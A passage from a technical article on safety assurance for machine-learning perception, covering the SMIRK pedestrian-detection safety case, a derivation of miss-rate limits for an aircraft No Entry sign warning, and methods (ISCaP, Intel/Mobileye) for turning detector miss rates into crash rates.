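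Experts using the list can evidently find the difficult parts of an image. The result does not show that any particular entry makes a learned detector miss a pedestrian, because the six algorithms were conventional and their errors were measurement errors.

### From a weakness in training to a missed pedestrian

One network may miss a pedestrian in a difficult image while another detects the pedestrian in the same image. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) connects such differences to how engineers built the network. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leaves the network with an insufficiency. When a triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, the network makes an error. If the software that processes the network's output does not correct the error, the system can fail and the vehicle can act unsafely.

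Engineers can break this chain in two places. Design-time measures remove causes before release, and operation-time measures catch errors while the vehicle is driving. These are three rows, slightly simplified, from Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Lack of robustness | The network is sensitive to minor changes in the image | Training on deliberately disturbed images | Certificates that small disturbances cannot change the result |
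| Miss | Lack of generalisation | The specification leaves out relevant cases | Balanced training set | Comparison with data from other sensors |
| False positive | Lack of generalisation | Conditions differ from those in training | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Burton warns that for some errors, such as misses, "no effective operation-time measures may exist". The table lists two operation-time measures for misses, but they may not be effective. Later software can examine a false positive in the detector's output and discard it, but a miss leaves nothing there to examine. Checking for misses therefore requires information from elsewhere, such as a radar echo where the camera network detected nobody. A later section covers whether a second sensor or a run-time monitor can supply this information reliably.

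Burton defines the diagnostic coverage of operation-time measures as the share of errors they catch. If they catch 90% of false positives, the network can produce ten times as many as the vehicle can tolerate. But if they catch no misses, the network has to meet the limit for misses on its own. Burton therefore suggests that designers may do well to reduce misses during training and accept some scattered false positives, which a filter can remove.

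All this presupposes a requirement precise enough to fail. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is not, because it leaves open at what distance, how far hidden, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Burton writes a requirement as a contract: whenever the input satisfies the assumptions A, the output must satisfy the guarantee G. Since nobody can test every possible image, the practical condition is probabilistic:

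P(G holds, given A) ≥ the acceptance criterion

This probability depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on the road, and Burton notes that for automated driving nobody can know that distribution exactly. A failure rate measured on test images approximates the rate on the road only as well as the images represent the scenes that occur there.

### A complete safety case: SMIRK

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues published the full safety case for SMIRK, which combined the SOTIF loop with AMLAS, a University of York method with six stages and 34 pieces of documentation.

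SMIRK's developers kept its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, as small as they could. SMIRK drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, upright and moving in a straight line at constant speed. A person sitting or lying on the road is outside the ODD.

A workshop identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). The team used these hazards to derive limits for the pedestrian recognition component. The table compares the main limits with the results of the final test. The last column includes the autoencoder, which SMIRK uses to check for unfamiliar images.

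| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but its result on the fourth is doubtful. As written, that requirement is that 99% of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain more, but the team's results table uses a limit of 3%. The complete system's rate was 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The 93% figure also has a weak basis, because the team took it from a worked example in AMLAS and checked it in simulation, without deriving it from a tolerable number of crashes.

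The team had eight simulated human figures walk 616 routes each and trained the network on three of them: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a businessman. A separate group ran the final test on three figures that had never been shown to the network: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

The autoencoder is a second network, which compresses the part of the image around a detection by about 97% and then tries to restore it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it restores familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly. If the difference between original and copy exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection. The check removed every false detection of a cube or pyramid. The first section gave its price in added misses, and the results by figure show who paid it:

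| Figure (about 69,300 images each, all distances) | Misses, detector alone | Misses with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the added misses, probably because nobody in the training images dressed like him. All the added misses occurred within 50 m, where the car has to decide whether to brake. Each figure appears in roughly 30,700 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 8% of them, more than the 7% that the requirement allows, even though the average miss rate was 3.2%. Borg's team checked whether SMIRK met its limits for one figure alone, but they chose the child, who had the most misses overall.

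AMLAS also requires a log of known weaknesses, and SMIRK's log has three main entries. The autoencoder is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK switches it off for objects nearer than 10 m.

Partly visible pedestrians are the second weakness. The detector missed them in 16% of images, and the complete system missed them in 22%. "Partly visible" here means cut off by the edge of the image, because the ODD contains nothing that could block the view of a person. The case therefore provides no evidence about detecting the child behind the parked van.

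The third is distant children. SMIRK missed the child in 24% of images beyond 80 m but in only 0.6% within 80 m. The distant misses hardly matter at the speeds SMIRK allows, because at 70 km/h its four-second limit on the time to collision corresponds to 78 m from a standing pedestrian. At 100 km/h the limit would correspond to 111 m, and the misses would matter a great deal.

Finally, the team ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with an object such as a cone, then repeated them with every number in the scenarios shifted at random by up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for no object. In two of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one of these, the pedestrian started only 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3 m/s before the impact.

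The other collision is harder to explain. A pedestrian 20 m away ran toward a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start, it would have slowed to about 6 m/s before the impact. The log shows no delay between the radar's alert and the braking, so the alert itself may have come late, which a test of the camera network alone could not have revealed.

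### What a simulator-only safety case cannot show

SMIRK's simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, and Borg and colleagues regard this as a serious limit on their evidence about false alarms. The tests show that SMIRK does not brake for cones and cubes, but not whether it would brake for deer, litter bins or advertising posters with people on them.

The same limit applies to misses. The tests include only triggering conditions that somebody thought of and scripted, so they cannot uncover unknown ones or show how often known ones occur on real roads. The sensors are also simplified. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the team warns that better radar models might have changed the results. In earlier work, members of the team found that similar scenarios can turn out quite differently in two simulators. The team states that nobody should use SMIRK in a real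 vehicle.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the framework behind the regulatory approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. The framework covers hardware and software faults, performance limitations and gaps in the specification, and it combines qualitative analysis with statistical methods. Its target is a positive risk balance, meaning the system should prevent more harm than it causes.

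### ISO/PAS 8800

When the SMIRK team published its case in 2022, a standard for machine learning in road vehicles was still in preparation. ISO published it in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, to meet an urgent need before a full international standard exists. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and SOTIF with guidance on the AI component, including its training and test data.

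A hazard analysis of missed detections also has to cover components that safety analyses have traditionally left out. Under ISO 26262, a component rated "QM" (quality management) needs no special safety measures, and such components have usually been excluded. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that AI components with this rating can contribute to SOTIF hazards, and that developers must reassess them to comply with ISO/PAS 8800, which they still call an emerging standard. Suppose a learned function brightens the camera image and is rated QM because the car can drive without it. If it washes out a pedestrian in a pale coat, the detector misses a person it would have found in the original image.

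### How long should the list be?

An analyst can measure how many of the listed hazards appear in the test data. Of the 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision, Zendel and colleagues found 76 in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes, and 57 and 34 in two collections of indoor scenes. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) extended the comparison to five collections and listed test cases that none of them contained. Such figures help a team decide what to record next, but they cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the list.

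The list was certainly incomplete, and its authors did not consider it final. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports that it had grown to more than 1,000 entries. In the annotated copy, at least four entries on light sources contain only the word "MISSING". The number of entries also overstates the list's breadth, because many only refer to another entry.

Conditions can also combine. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* argues that a test set for a safety-critical use must contain every known relevant effect, and perhaps their interactions. The 289 hazards form 41,616 pairs, too many for any team to stage one by one.

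Even SMIRK's small domain was too large to test in full. The designers reduced 2,430 combinations of figure, position, direction and speed to 25 scenarios. They say these include every pair of values, but six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, more than 25 scenarios can cover. In the published scenarios, only the businesswoman comes straight toward the car, and in that test the car hit her at almost full speed. No test of the complete system had a child come straight toward the car.

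An analyst could use a statistical method called capture-recapture to estimate roughly how many triggering conditions a hazard analysis has missed. Borg's team used it to estimate how many problems remained in its specifications after several reviewers had read them separately. Suppose one person finds 40 conditions and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's conditions. If that person also found half of all the conditions, the total is 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training overlook the same things.

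Road testing can help estimate how likely the next miss is to have a cause not yet found, with less reliance on the analysts' imagination. Suppose a fleet records 200 misses and engineers trace each one to a condition. If ten of those conditions occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a 10/200, or 5%, chance that the next miss comes from a new condition. A team could keep testing until this figure falls below a limit set in advance, and start again when the car enters a new city or season. The method works only if somebody notices the misses, and a car keeps no record of a pedestrian whom none of its sensors reported.

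## How often may the detector in a braking system miss an object in a single image?

SMIRK's developers did not derive its 93% detection target from a tolerable number of crashes. Aviation engineers have published such a derivation for a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs. They start with how often a hazard is allowed to occur, decide what share of those occurrences the detector may cause, and convert that share into a maximum miss rate per image. The maximum is about 12%, and they set the requirement at 10%, which leaves a margin.

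Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues introduced the example in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). A year later, Ganesh Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, corrected and extended their analysis in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

### The braking aid

No Entry signs at airports mark areas that aircraft must not enter. A crew that taxis past one may meet other aircraft head-on or roll onto a road. The braking aid uses a neural network to detect the sign in each image from a forward-facing camera. A confirmation rule is then applied to twelve successive results, and if it confirms a sign, the system warns the crew. The design also includes automatic braking, but Pai analyses only the warning.

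The number twelve follows from the time available for detection. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 m every second. It travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The network has to find signs from 85 m away, so about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, remain for detection. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds is about ten a second, the same rate as SMIRK's.

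### From a minor hazard to one failure in 5,000

Aviation rules allow less harmful hazards to occur more often. The limit, called a quantitative safety objective, is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour for a "minor" hazard, one that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work. A missing warning counts as minor here because the pilots are supposed to be looking for the signs themselves, and the system only helps if they are distracted.

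Severity also determines how strictly engineers must develop a system, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures with no effect on safety. The Institute of Flight System Dynamics at the Technical University of Munich planned three versions of a runway sign reader around the same kind of network. The version that only announces signs needs level D, the one that also makes emergency stops at "do-not-enter" signs needs level C, and the one for aircraft without a pilot needs level A or B.

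The engineers use a fault tree to divide the safety objective among the parts of the system. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026). Engineers start with an unwanted event, called the top event, and trace its causes down through logic gates to basic events, such as the failure of a single part. Any one of the causes below an OR gate is enough to produce the event above it, while an AND gate requires all of them to occur together. If two independent causes each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the resulting probability is about 2 in 1,000 under an OR gate and 1 in a million under an AND gate.

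Dmitriev and colleagues listed two hazards: loss of the warning without the crew noticing, and malfunction. They counted a missed sign as a loss and only unnecessary warnings as malfunctions. Pai objects that a warning can fail to appear while every part of the system is running, because the network did not recognise the sign. Pai therefore divides malfunctions into unnecessary and missing warnings, and reserves "loss" for a system that is unavailable.

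The correction matters because different measures address the two cases. A self-test before taxiing can detect a dead warning unit, but not that the network will miss the next sign.

In the corrected tree, a malfunction of the warning can come from the warning display, the braking controller or a random hardware failure. The controller in turn malfunctions if the sign detector gives it a wrong result. There is no second detector, so no AND gate softens the effect of a missed sign. Pai keeps the numbers from the earlier paper, which lead to the detector's budget as follows:

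| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Limit for a minor hazard | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| The same limit over a four-hour flight | 4 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Share allotted to signs the detector fails to confirm | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| Divided by an average of two signs per flight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation |

The last line allows one unconfirmed sign in 5,000 taxi operations, if the aircraft encounters one sign before take-off and one after landing. The detector's share in the third line, a tenth of the total, is a design choice. Engineers could make it larger if the other parts were reliable enough to stay within a smaller share.

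### Six detections in twelve images

If the system relied on a single image, the network would have to miss no more than 1 sign in 5,000. The confirmation rule lets the network miss signs in single images much more often, because it accepts a sign once the network has detected it in any six of the twelve images. The system fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Dmitriev and colleagues called this step tracking, although it only counts detections.

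Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If the misses are independent of each other, the binomial distribution gives the probability that the system fails to confirm a sign:

P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. Seven misses can occur in 792 ways, and at p = 0.1 each way has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, so together they contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 20,000 taxi operations. This is a quarter of the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which the failure probability reaches when p is about 0.124.

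At a miss rate of 20%, the system would fail to confirm about one sign in 256, nearly eighty times as many as at the required 10%.

The number of detections required for confirmation has a large effect too:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Failures at a 10% miss rate | Highest miss rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.4% |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3% |

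(Pai reads slightly higher limits from a graph, 17.7% for five detections and 8.7% for seven.) Requiring five detections or fewer would let the system tolerate more misses, but it would also make phantom signs more likely. If the network reported a phantom in 10% of images, again independently, requiring five detections would confirm one about eight times as often as requiring six.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose five and allowed a per-image miss rate of up to 0.19. By the binomial formula, this combination fails 4 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, twice the limit. Pai criticises them for using, without much justification, the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare. But the approximation alone does not explain the higher figure, because a Poisson calculation with the same average number of misses gives a failure probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻³, which would have required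 a lower miss rate. The binomial result equals the budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ before it is divided between two signs, although this may be a coincidence.

A 10% miss rate is a lenient requirement. SMIRK's network missed only 0.18% of nearby pedestrians in simulation. The aviation requirement defines a miss strictly, since a detection counts only if both the box and the class are correct, but it can allow more misses because a pilot is watching. A car that drives without supervision has no one watching, and hitting a pedestrian is much worse than a minor hazard. Yet even with a budget a hundred times smaller, the formula would allow the network to miss the sign in about 6% of images. The formula allows this many misses because it assumes that misses in successive images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is not the case. A later section examines this assumption.

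Pai also requires that the share of misses in a twelve-image window not exceed 18.7%, which is harder to justify. This is the average number of misses at p = 0.1 plus one standard deviation, 1.2 + 1.04, divided by twelve. Three misses already exceed the limit, although the confirmation rule can tolerate six, and a network that meets the 10% requirement exactly would have three or more in about 11% of windows. The limit is therefore more useful as a warning sign in testing than as a condition for every window.

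### How many test images are enough?

A test on a limited number of images only estimates the true miss rate. If a network misses 10 signs in 100 images, its true rate could easily be 15%, which is above the limit. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images a test needs:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ηε²)

Here η is the number of independent test images and ε is the largest error the engineers will accept. If δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger error, solving for η gives:

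η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The gap between the required miss rate and the limit is 0.124 − 0.1 = 0.024. Pai allows a measurement error of half this gap, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. The number of images needed is then ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²), which rounds up to 26,393.

If the network misses the sign in no more than 10% of the test images, engineers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. At that rate, if misses are independent, the system would fail to confirm a sign about once in 9,500 taxi operations, which is about half the allowed rate.

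Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the two probabilities are unrelated. The safety objective limits how often the hazard occurs per hour of flight, whereas δ limits the risk that one test gives a badly misleading result. Such a result would affect every flight of every aircraft with that network.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so its bound is conservative. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would need about 6,800 images for the same margin and confidence. With either method, halving ε quadruples the number of images needed.

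The test supports the conclusion only under certain conditions:

- The images must be independent. Twelve pictures of the same sign, taken within 1.2 seconds, provide much less information than twelve pictures of different signs. If testers use only one image from each approach, they need 26,393 approaches.
- They must represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. A test at sunny airports shows little about snow.
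- The network must not have learned from them. Pai suggests using the calculation for the training set too, but training fits the network to those very images, so the simple formula no longer applies.

Even a perfectly measured miss rate per image does not establish how often the complete system fails to confirm a sign, which matters most. Testers could measure this directly by counting approaches instead of images. If the system confirms the sign in 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. For 99.9% confidence, they would need about 34,500 approaches. That is not many more than the 26,393 approaches above, and the direct test is valid whether or not misses within an approach are independent.

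### Can a fixed network have a failure probability?

Aviation safety assessments do not assign failure probabilities to software. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains in its concept paper on machine learning that these assessments treat only hardware as failing at random. Software developers follow a strict process meant to leave few errors, and nobody calculates how often the remaining ones will occur. Pai follows this convention for the ordinary software in the fault tree by leaving out its programming errors. However, Pai includes the network as a basic event with a probability, and acknowledges that this departs from the usual method.

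The case against doing so is that a trained network misses objects in the same images every time, whereas hardware fails at random. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a guideline for machine learning in aircraft on this basis. Their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified".

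This all-or-nothing test is difficult to apply to an object detector, because every detector misses something. Even if the network is classed as software, its developers must decide how many misses are acceptable. The same slides describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors.

Pai agrees that the network is deterministic and finds the randomness in its inputs. The failure probability is the total probability of all the images that the network gets wrong:

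P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x), summed over all possible images x

Here P(x) is the probability that the aircraft encounters image x, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network misses every sign in low sun and no others. Its failure probability is 10% at an airport where 10% of the images contain low sun, and 20% at one where 20% do. The failure probability therefore depends on the environment as well as the network, so the fault tree needs a new value if the environment changes.

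Pai also shows that this probability equals what machine-learning researchers call generalisation error, if every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0. A team can therefore estimate a probability for the fault tree from the miss rate on a representative test set.

Nobody can predict from a network's design which new images it will get wrong. However, EUROCAE's description of AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", in the remit of its working group on AI, is misleading for a network that no longer learns.

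Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA also expects test results to provide a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure will occur. It then expects engineers to work out how later processing, such as a confirmation rule, changes that estimate. The paper warns that such error rates are averages, and suggests looking for operating conditions in which errors cluster. In a footnote, it calls relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "challenging" and says this needs more research. Until EASA has more experience, it will not accept learned components that need the two strictest levels, A and B. The warning for No Entry signs needs a less strict level, but the version for aircraft without a pilot needs one of those two.

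Pai also defends the use of the binomial formula. A network that misses at random falls between the best possible network, which always detects the sign, and the worst, which always misses it. Pai therefore regards a requirement based on random misses as the minimum for any network. The formula only sets the requirement, and testers must check the finished system on real sequences of images.

The second half of this defence is stronger than the first. A network that misses one sign in ten throughout the approach, and always detects the other nine, meets the 10% requirement per image but fails in 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the limit. Only a test of whole approaches would expose it. Pai does limit the complete system to 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation, so such a network would not pass if somebody tested it on enough approaches.

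Engineers have not settled on one method. Paul, Prince and colleagues, in a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, use structured arguments from stated premises to assess a learned system that aligns aircraft with the runway. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, limits how often a network's error may exceed a threshold, but leaves deriving a failure probability per flight hour to future work. The rules are also still changing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving toward separate requirements for each area of aviation.

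### False alarms and disturbed images

Pai derives the 12.4% limit only for situations where a No Entry sign is present, and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. The calculation therefore leaves out false positives, although the fault tree includes them in the same event as misses. Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. If false positives were allotted half the budget, the highest tolerable miss rate would fall from 12.4% to about 11.1%, so the 10% requirement would still be within the limit.

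The limit on false positives could be much tighter, because the aircraft passes a sign only briefly but the network can raise a false alarm at any time while taxiing. At ten images a second, a ten-minute taxi contains 500 separate windows of twelve images, and the rule could confirm a nonexistent sign in any of them. To keep the chance of a false warning below 10⁻⁴ for the whole taxi, the network could report phantom signs in no more than about 2.5% of images, even if the phantoms appeared independently. A phantom caused by a fixed object, such as a red advertisement, would probably appear in many images in a row, making the rule more likely to confirm it.

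The derivation also leaves out robustness, the ability to cope with blur, dirt on the lens and other disturbances. Pai proposes dividing the tolerable error into one part for disturbed images and another for ordinary new ones. If disturbances accounted for three of the 12.4 percentage points, only 9.4 would remain for ordinary images, so a network that missed 10% of signs in clean test images would no longer be good enough.

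## How is a detector's miss rate turned into a crash rate?

The No Entry sign calculation starts from a tolerable hazard rate and works down to the detector. Car developers often need to do the reverse and estimate how many crashes a miss rate measured on test images would cause. That number depends on how often the car is in a situation where a miss matters, how many frames (single camera images or lidar scans) the detector can miss before it is too late to brake, and whether a crash then follows.

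Two groups have published ways to combine these quantities. Rick Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, calculate a crash probability for one kind of encounter at a time. A team at Intel and Mobileye multiplies an hourly error rate by the share of driving time in which an error would be dangerous. Both groups tried their method on the lidar detector PointPillars. The first group's result works out to at most one crash per 125 hours of driving, and the second group's to one crash every 25 minutes.

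### From single misses to hazardous patterns

*The missing link*, by Salay's team, presents a template called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception) for the part of a safety case that connects a target for the whole vehicle to the detector's test results. Earlier safety cases left this part out. One set a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and stated that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of images, but gave no way to derive one figure from the other.

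ISCaP builds on misperceptions (frames with a wrong output, as mentioned earlier) and adds two definitions:

- A misperception pattern picks out drives by the errors they contain. An example is "the detector misses an object within 20 m in at least 30% of frames".
- A hazardous misperception pattern combines a misperception pattern with a driving scenario in which those errors cause a crash.

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches. The hazardous pattern consists of this scenario and every sequence of errors that would make the waiting car turn too early. If the waiting car were parked instead, the same errors would not form a hazardous pattern.

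### Three probabilities multiplied

For a scenario S and a misperception pattern M, the probability of a crash is:

P(crash, M, S) = P(S) × P(M | S) × P(crash | S, M)

The first factor is exposure, or how often the scenario occurs. The second is the chance that the detector produces the pattern during the scenario, and the third is the chance that a crash then follows. Multiplying them follows the chain rule of probability, so the result holds even if the factors are related, provided that engineers measure the second and third under the stated conditions.

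The total crash probability is the sum of the probabilities for all hazardous patterns, plus an allowance for unlisted patterns. Salay's team suggests taking the scenarios from a US government list that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, which would leave 0.6% for the allowance. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, and a detector may fail in situations that people handle easily.

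The second factor is the hardest to measure, because a good detector rarely produces a hazardous pattern. The team therefore divides it by perception conditions, such as rain, poor light or an unusual vehicle colour, which affect what the detector sees but not how the car moves:

P(M | S) = Σ P(M | S, c) × P(c | S), summed over the conditions c

The last term is the share of encounters in which condition c applies, which can differ from the condition's share of all driving. The paper's example is rain, which is more common when the road is slippery than at other times.

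### A stopped car ahead

In the worked example, a car drives at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) toward a stopped car, with PointPillars running at ten frames a second. The moving car brakes at 2.0 m/s² for a comfortable stop and at up to 2.9 m/s² in an emergency, which is weak for a modern car. To stop comfortably 4 m short of the obstacle, it begins braking 35 m away and takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

If the stopped car disappears from the object list during this time, the software releases the brakes and accelerates. The worst place for this to happen is 19.65 m from the stopped car, where the approaching car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 s of acceleration, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left, and emergency braking from that speed takes 15.4 m, so any longer interruption starting there causes a collision.

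At ten frames a second, 0.48 s is five frames. The tracker keeps the stopped car on the list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. If misses are independent, the binomial formula from the previous section gives the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames, where p is the miss rate per frame:

P(M | S) ≤ Σ C(55, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 14 to 55

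The formula counts any 14 misses, consecutive or not. This overstates the danger, because it counts two separate gaps of nine frames, which would be harmless. The team also sets the chance of a crash after 14 misses to 1.

The team measured p by testing PointPillars on frames with a car ahead, taken from KITTI, a collection of street scenes. The printed formula counts the frames without a miss, but the tables correctly give the miss rate. The recordings come from clear summer days in Karlsruhe, so the only special condition was crowding, defined as more than ten objects within 40 m.

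| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution (last two rows multiplied) | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or about one crash in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car.

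To estimate exposure, the team assumes a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 m. The moving car covers 1.11 m per frame, so an encounter ends in about 0.22% of frames. Multiplying 0.0022 by 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ gives the final figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

That figure is a probability per frame, or per tenth of a second of driving. If it were mistaken for an hourly rate, the car would seem safer than any human driver. If the car crashes in one of every 10,000 encounters and has an encounter every 500 m, it crashes about once every 5,000 km, or once every 125 hours at 40 km/h.

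### How 67 frames decide the result

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, even though PointPillars missed a smaller share of cars in them than in normal scenes. Their large contribution comes from the size of the test. With a measured miss rate m and N test frames, the team adds a margin for sampling error:

margin = 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N)

Using the upper limit adds 1.5 percentage points to the miss rate measured on 1,479 frames and 6.5 points to the rate measured on 67. The binomial formula magnifies this difference because a higher miss rate makes 14 misses far more likely. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same 4.5%, the upper limit would have been 5.9%, and the total would have fallen about ninefold, from 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, without any change to the detector.

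The margin is also too small for crowded scenes. It relies on the normal approximation, which the team considers adequate for more than 30 frames, but a rate of 0.045 in 67 frames is only three misses. The exact binomial limit at the same confidence is about 15.4%, well above the approximation's 11.0%. The table shows how much the choice of method matters.

| Miss rates used (normal, crowded) | Chance of the pattern per encounter | Driving time per crash |
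|---|---|---|
| Measured: 5.2%, 4.5% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 21,000 hours |
| The team's limits: 6.7%, 11.0% | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 125 hours |
| Exact limit for crowded scenes: 6.7%, 15.4% | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 8 hours |

All three rows describe the same detector and the same test.

Engineers can also use ISCaP in reverse, to derive a maximum miss rate from a target crash rate. A target of one crash per million hours at 40 km/h works out to about 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per encounter, for which the formula gives a maximum miss rate of 3.8% per frame. Reducing misses from 5.2% to 3.8% would therefore make crashes about fifty times rarer, which would be surprising. As with the No Entry signs, the result depends on the assumption that misses are independent. Salay's team notes that this assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. The evidence for this is in the next section.

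### How many misses does it take to crash?

The threshold of 14 misses applies to one car and one tracker. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki, of Salay's team, and Kuwajima of DENSO later examined a similar scenario using real driving software in a detailed simulator. They deleted detections of the stopped vehicle for a set number of consecutive frames, at the moment they calculated to be most dangerous, and ran each setting 100 times. No runs ended in a collision when detections were missing for 23 frames, 17% did at 24 frames, and all did at 27.

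Their calculation had predicted that up to 16 misses would be safe. It was conservative because it assumed full acceleration whenever the obstacle vanished, whereas the simulated car sped up more gently. Setting the chance of a crash to 1 above the threshold is reasonable here, since the chance rises from 0 to 1 within four frames, but the threshold has to be accurate. With a miss rate of 11%, the binomial formula gives a 1 in 485 chance of 14 misses in 55 frames, and about a 1 in 800 million chance of 24 misses in 56.

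The same paper extends the method to injury severity. For a car travelling at 54 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s², a collision occurs only if braking is interrupted for at least 1.97 s in total. An interruption of more than 3.57 s can cause an impact above 37 km/h, which falls in ISO 26262's most severe injury class. A team can therefore set a strict limit on long detection gaps and a looser one on short gaps.

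Some later work skips the step from single frames to patterns. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the ISCaP template to an off-the-shelf camera detector. They sorted images by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and excluded two of the ten groups because the detector was unreliable in them. In the other eight, the upper limit for hazardous misses was still 23% of frames. They multiplied this limit by the 0.0022 exposure to get 5.1 × 10⁻⁴.

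The paper describes a tracker that bridges nine missed frames, but its calculation treats every missed frame as a crash. This shortcut makes the detector look safer than the full method would, even though it seems cautious. At a miss rate of 23%, the full method's 55-frame formula gives a 40% chance of 14 or more misses per encounter.

### The Intel and Mobileye failure-rate model

Oboril and colleagues do not follow a sequence of misses through an encounter. They start from the number of severe errors per hour, λ_t, where t is the type of error: one that hides a danger, such as a miss, or one that invents a danger. They multiply it by p_t, the probability that the traffic situation at that moment would turn such an error into a collision:

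λ = Σ λ_t × p_t, summed over both types of error

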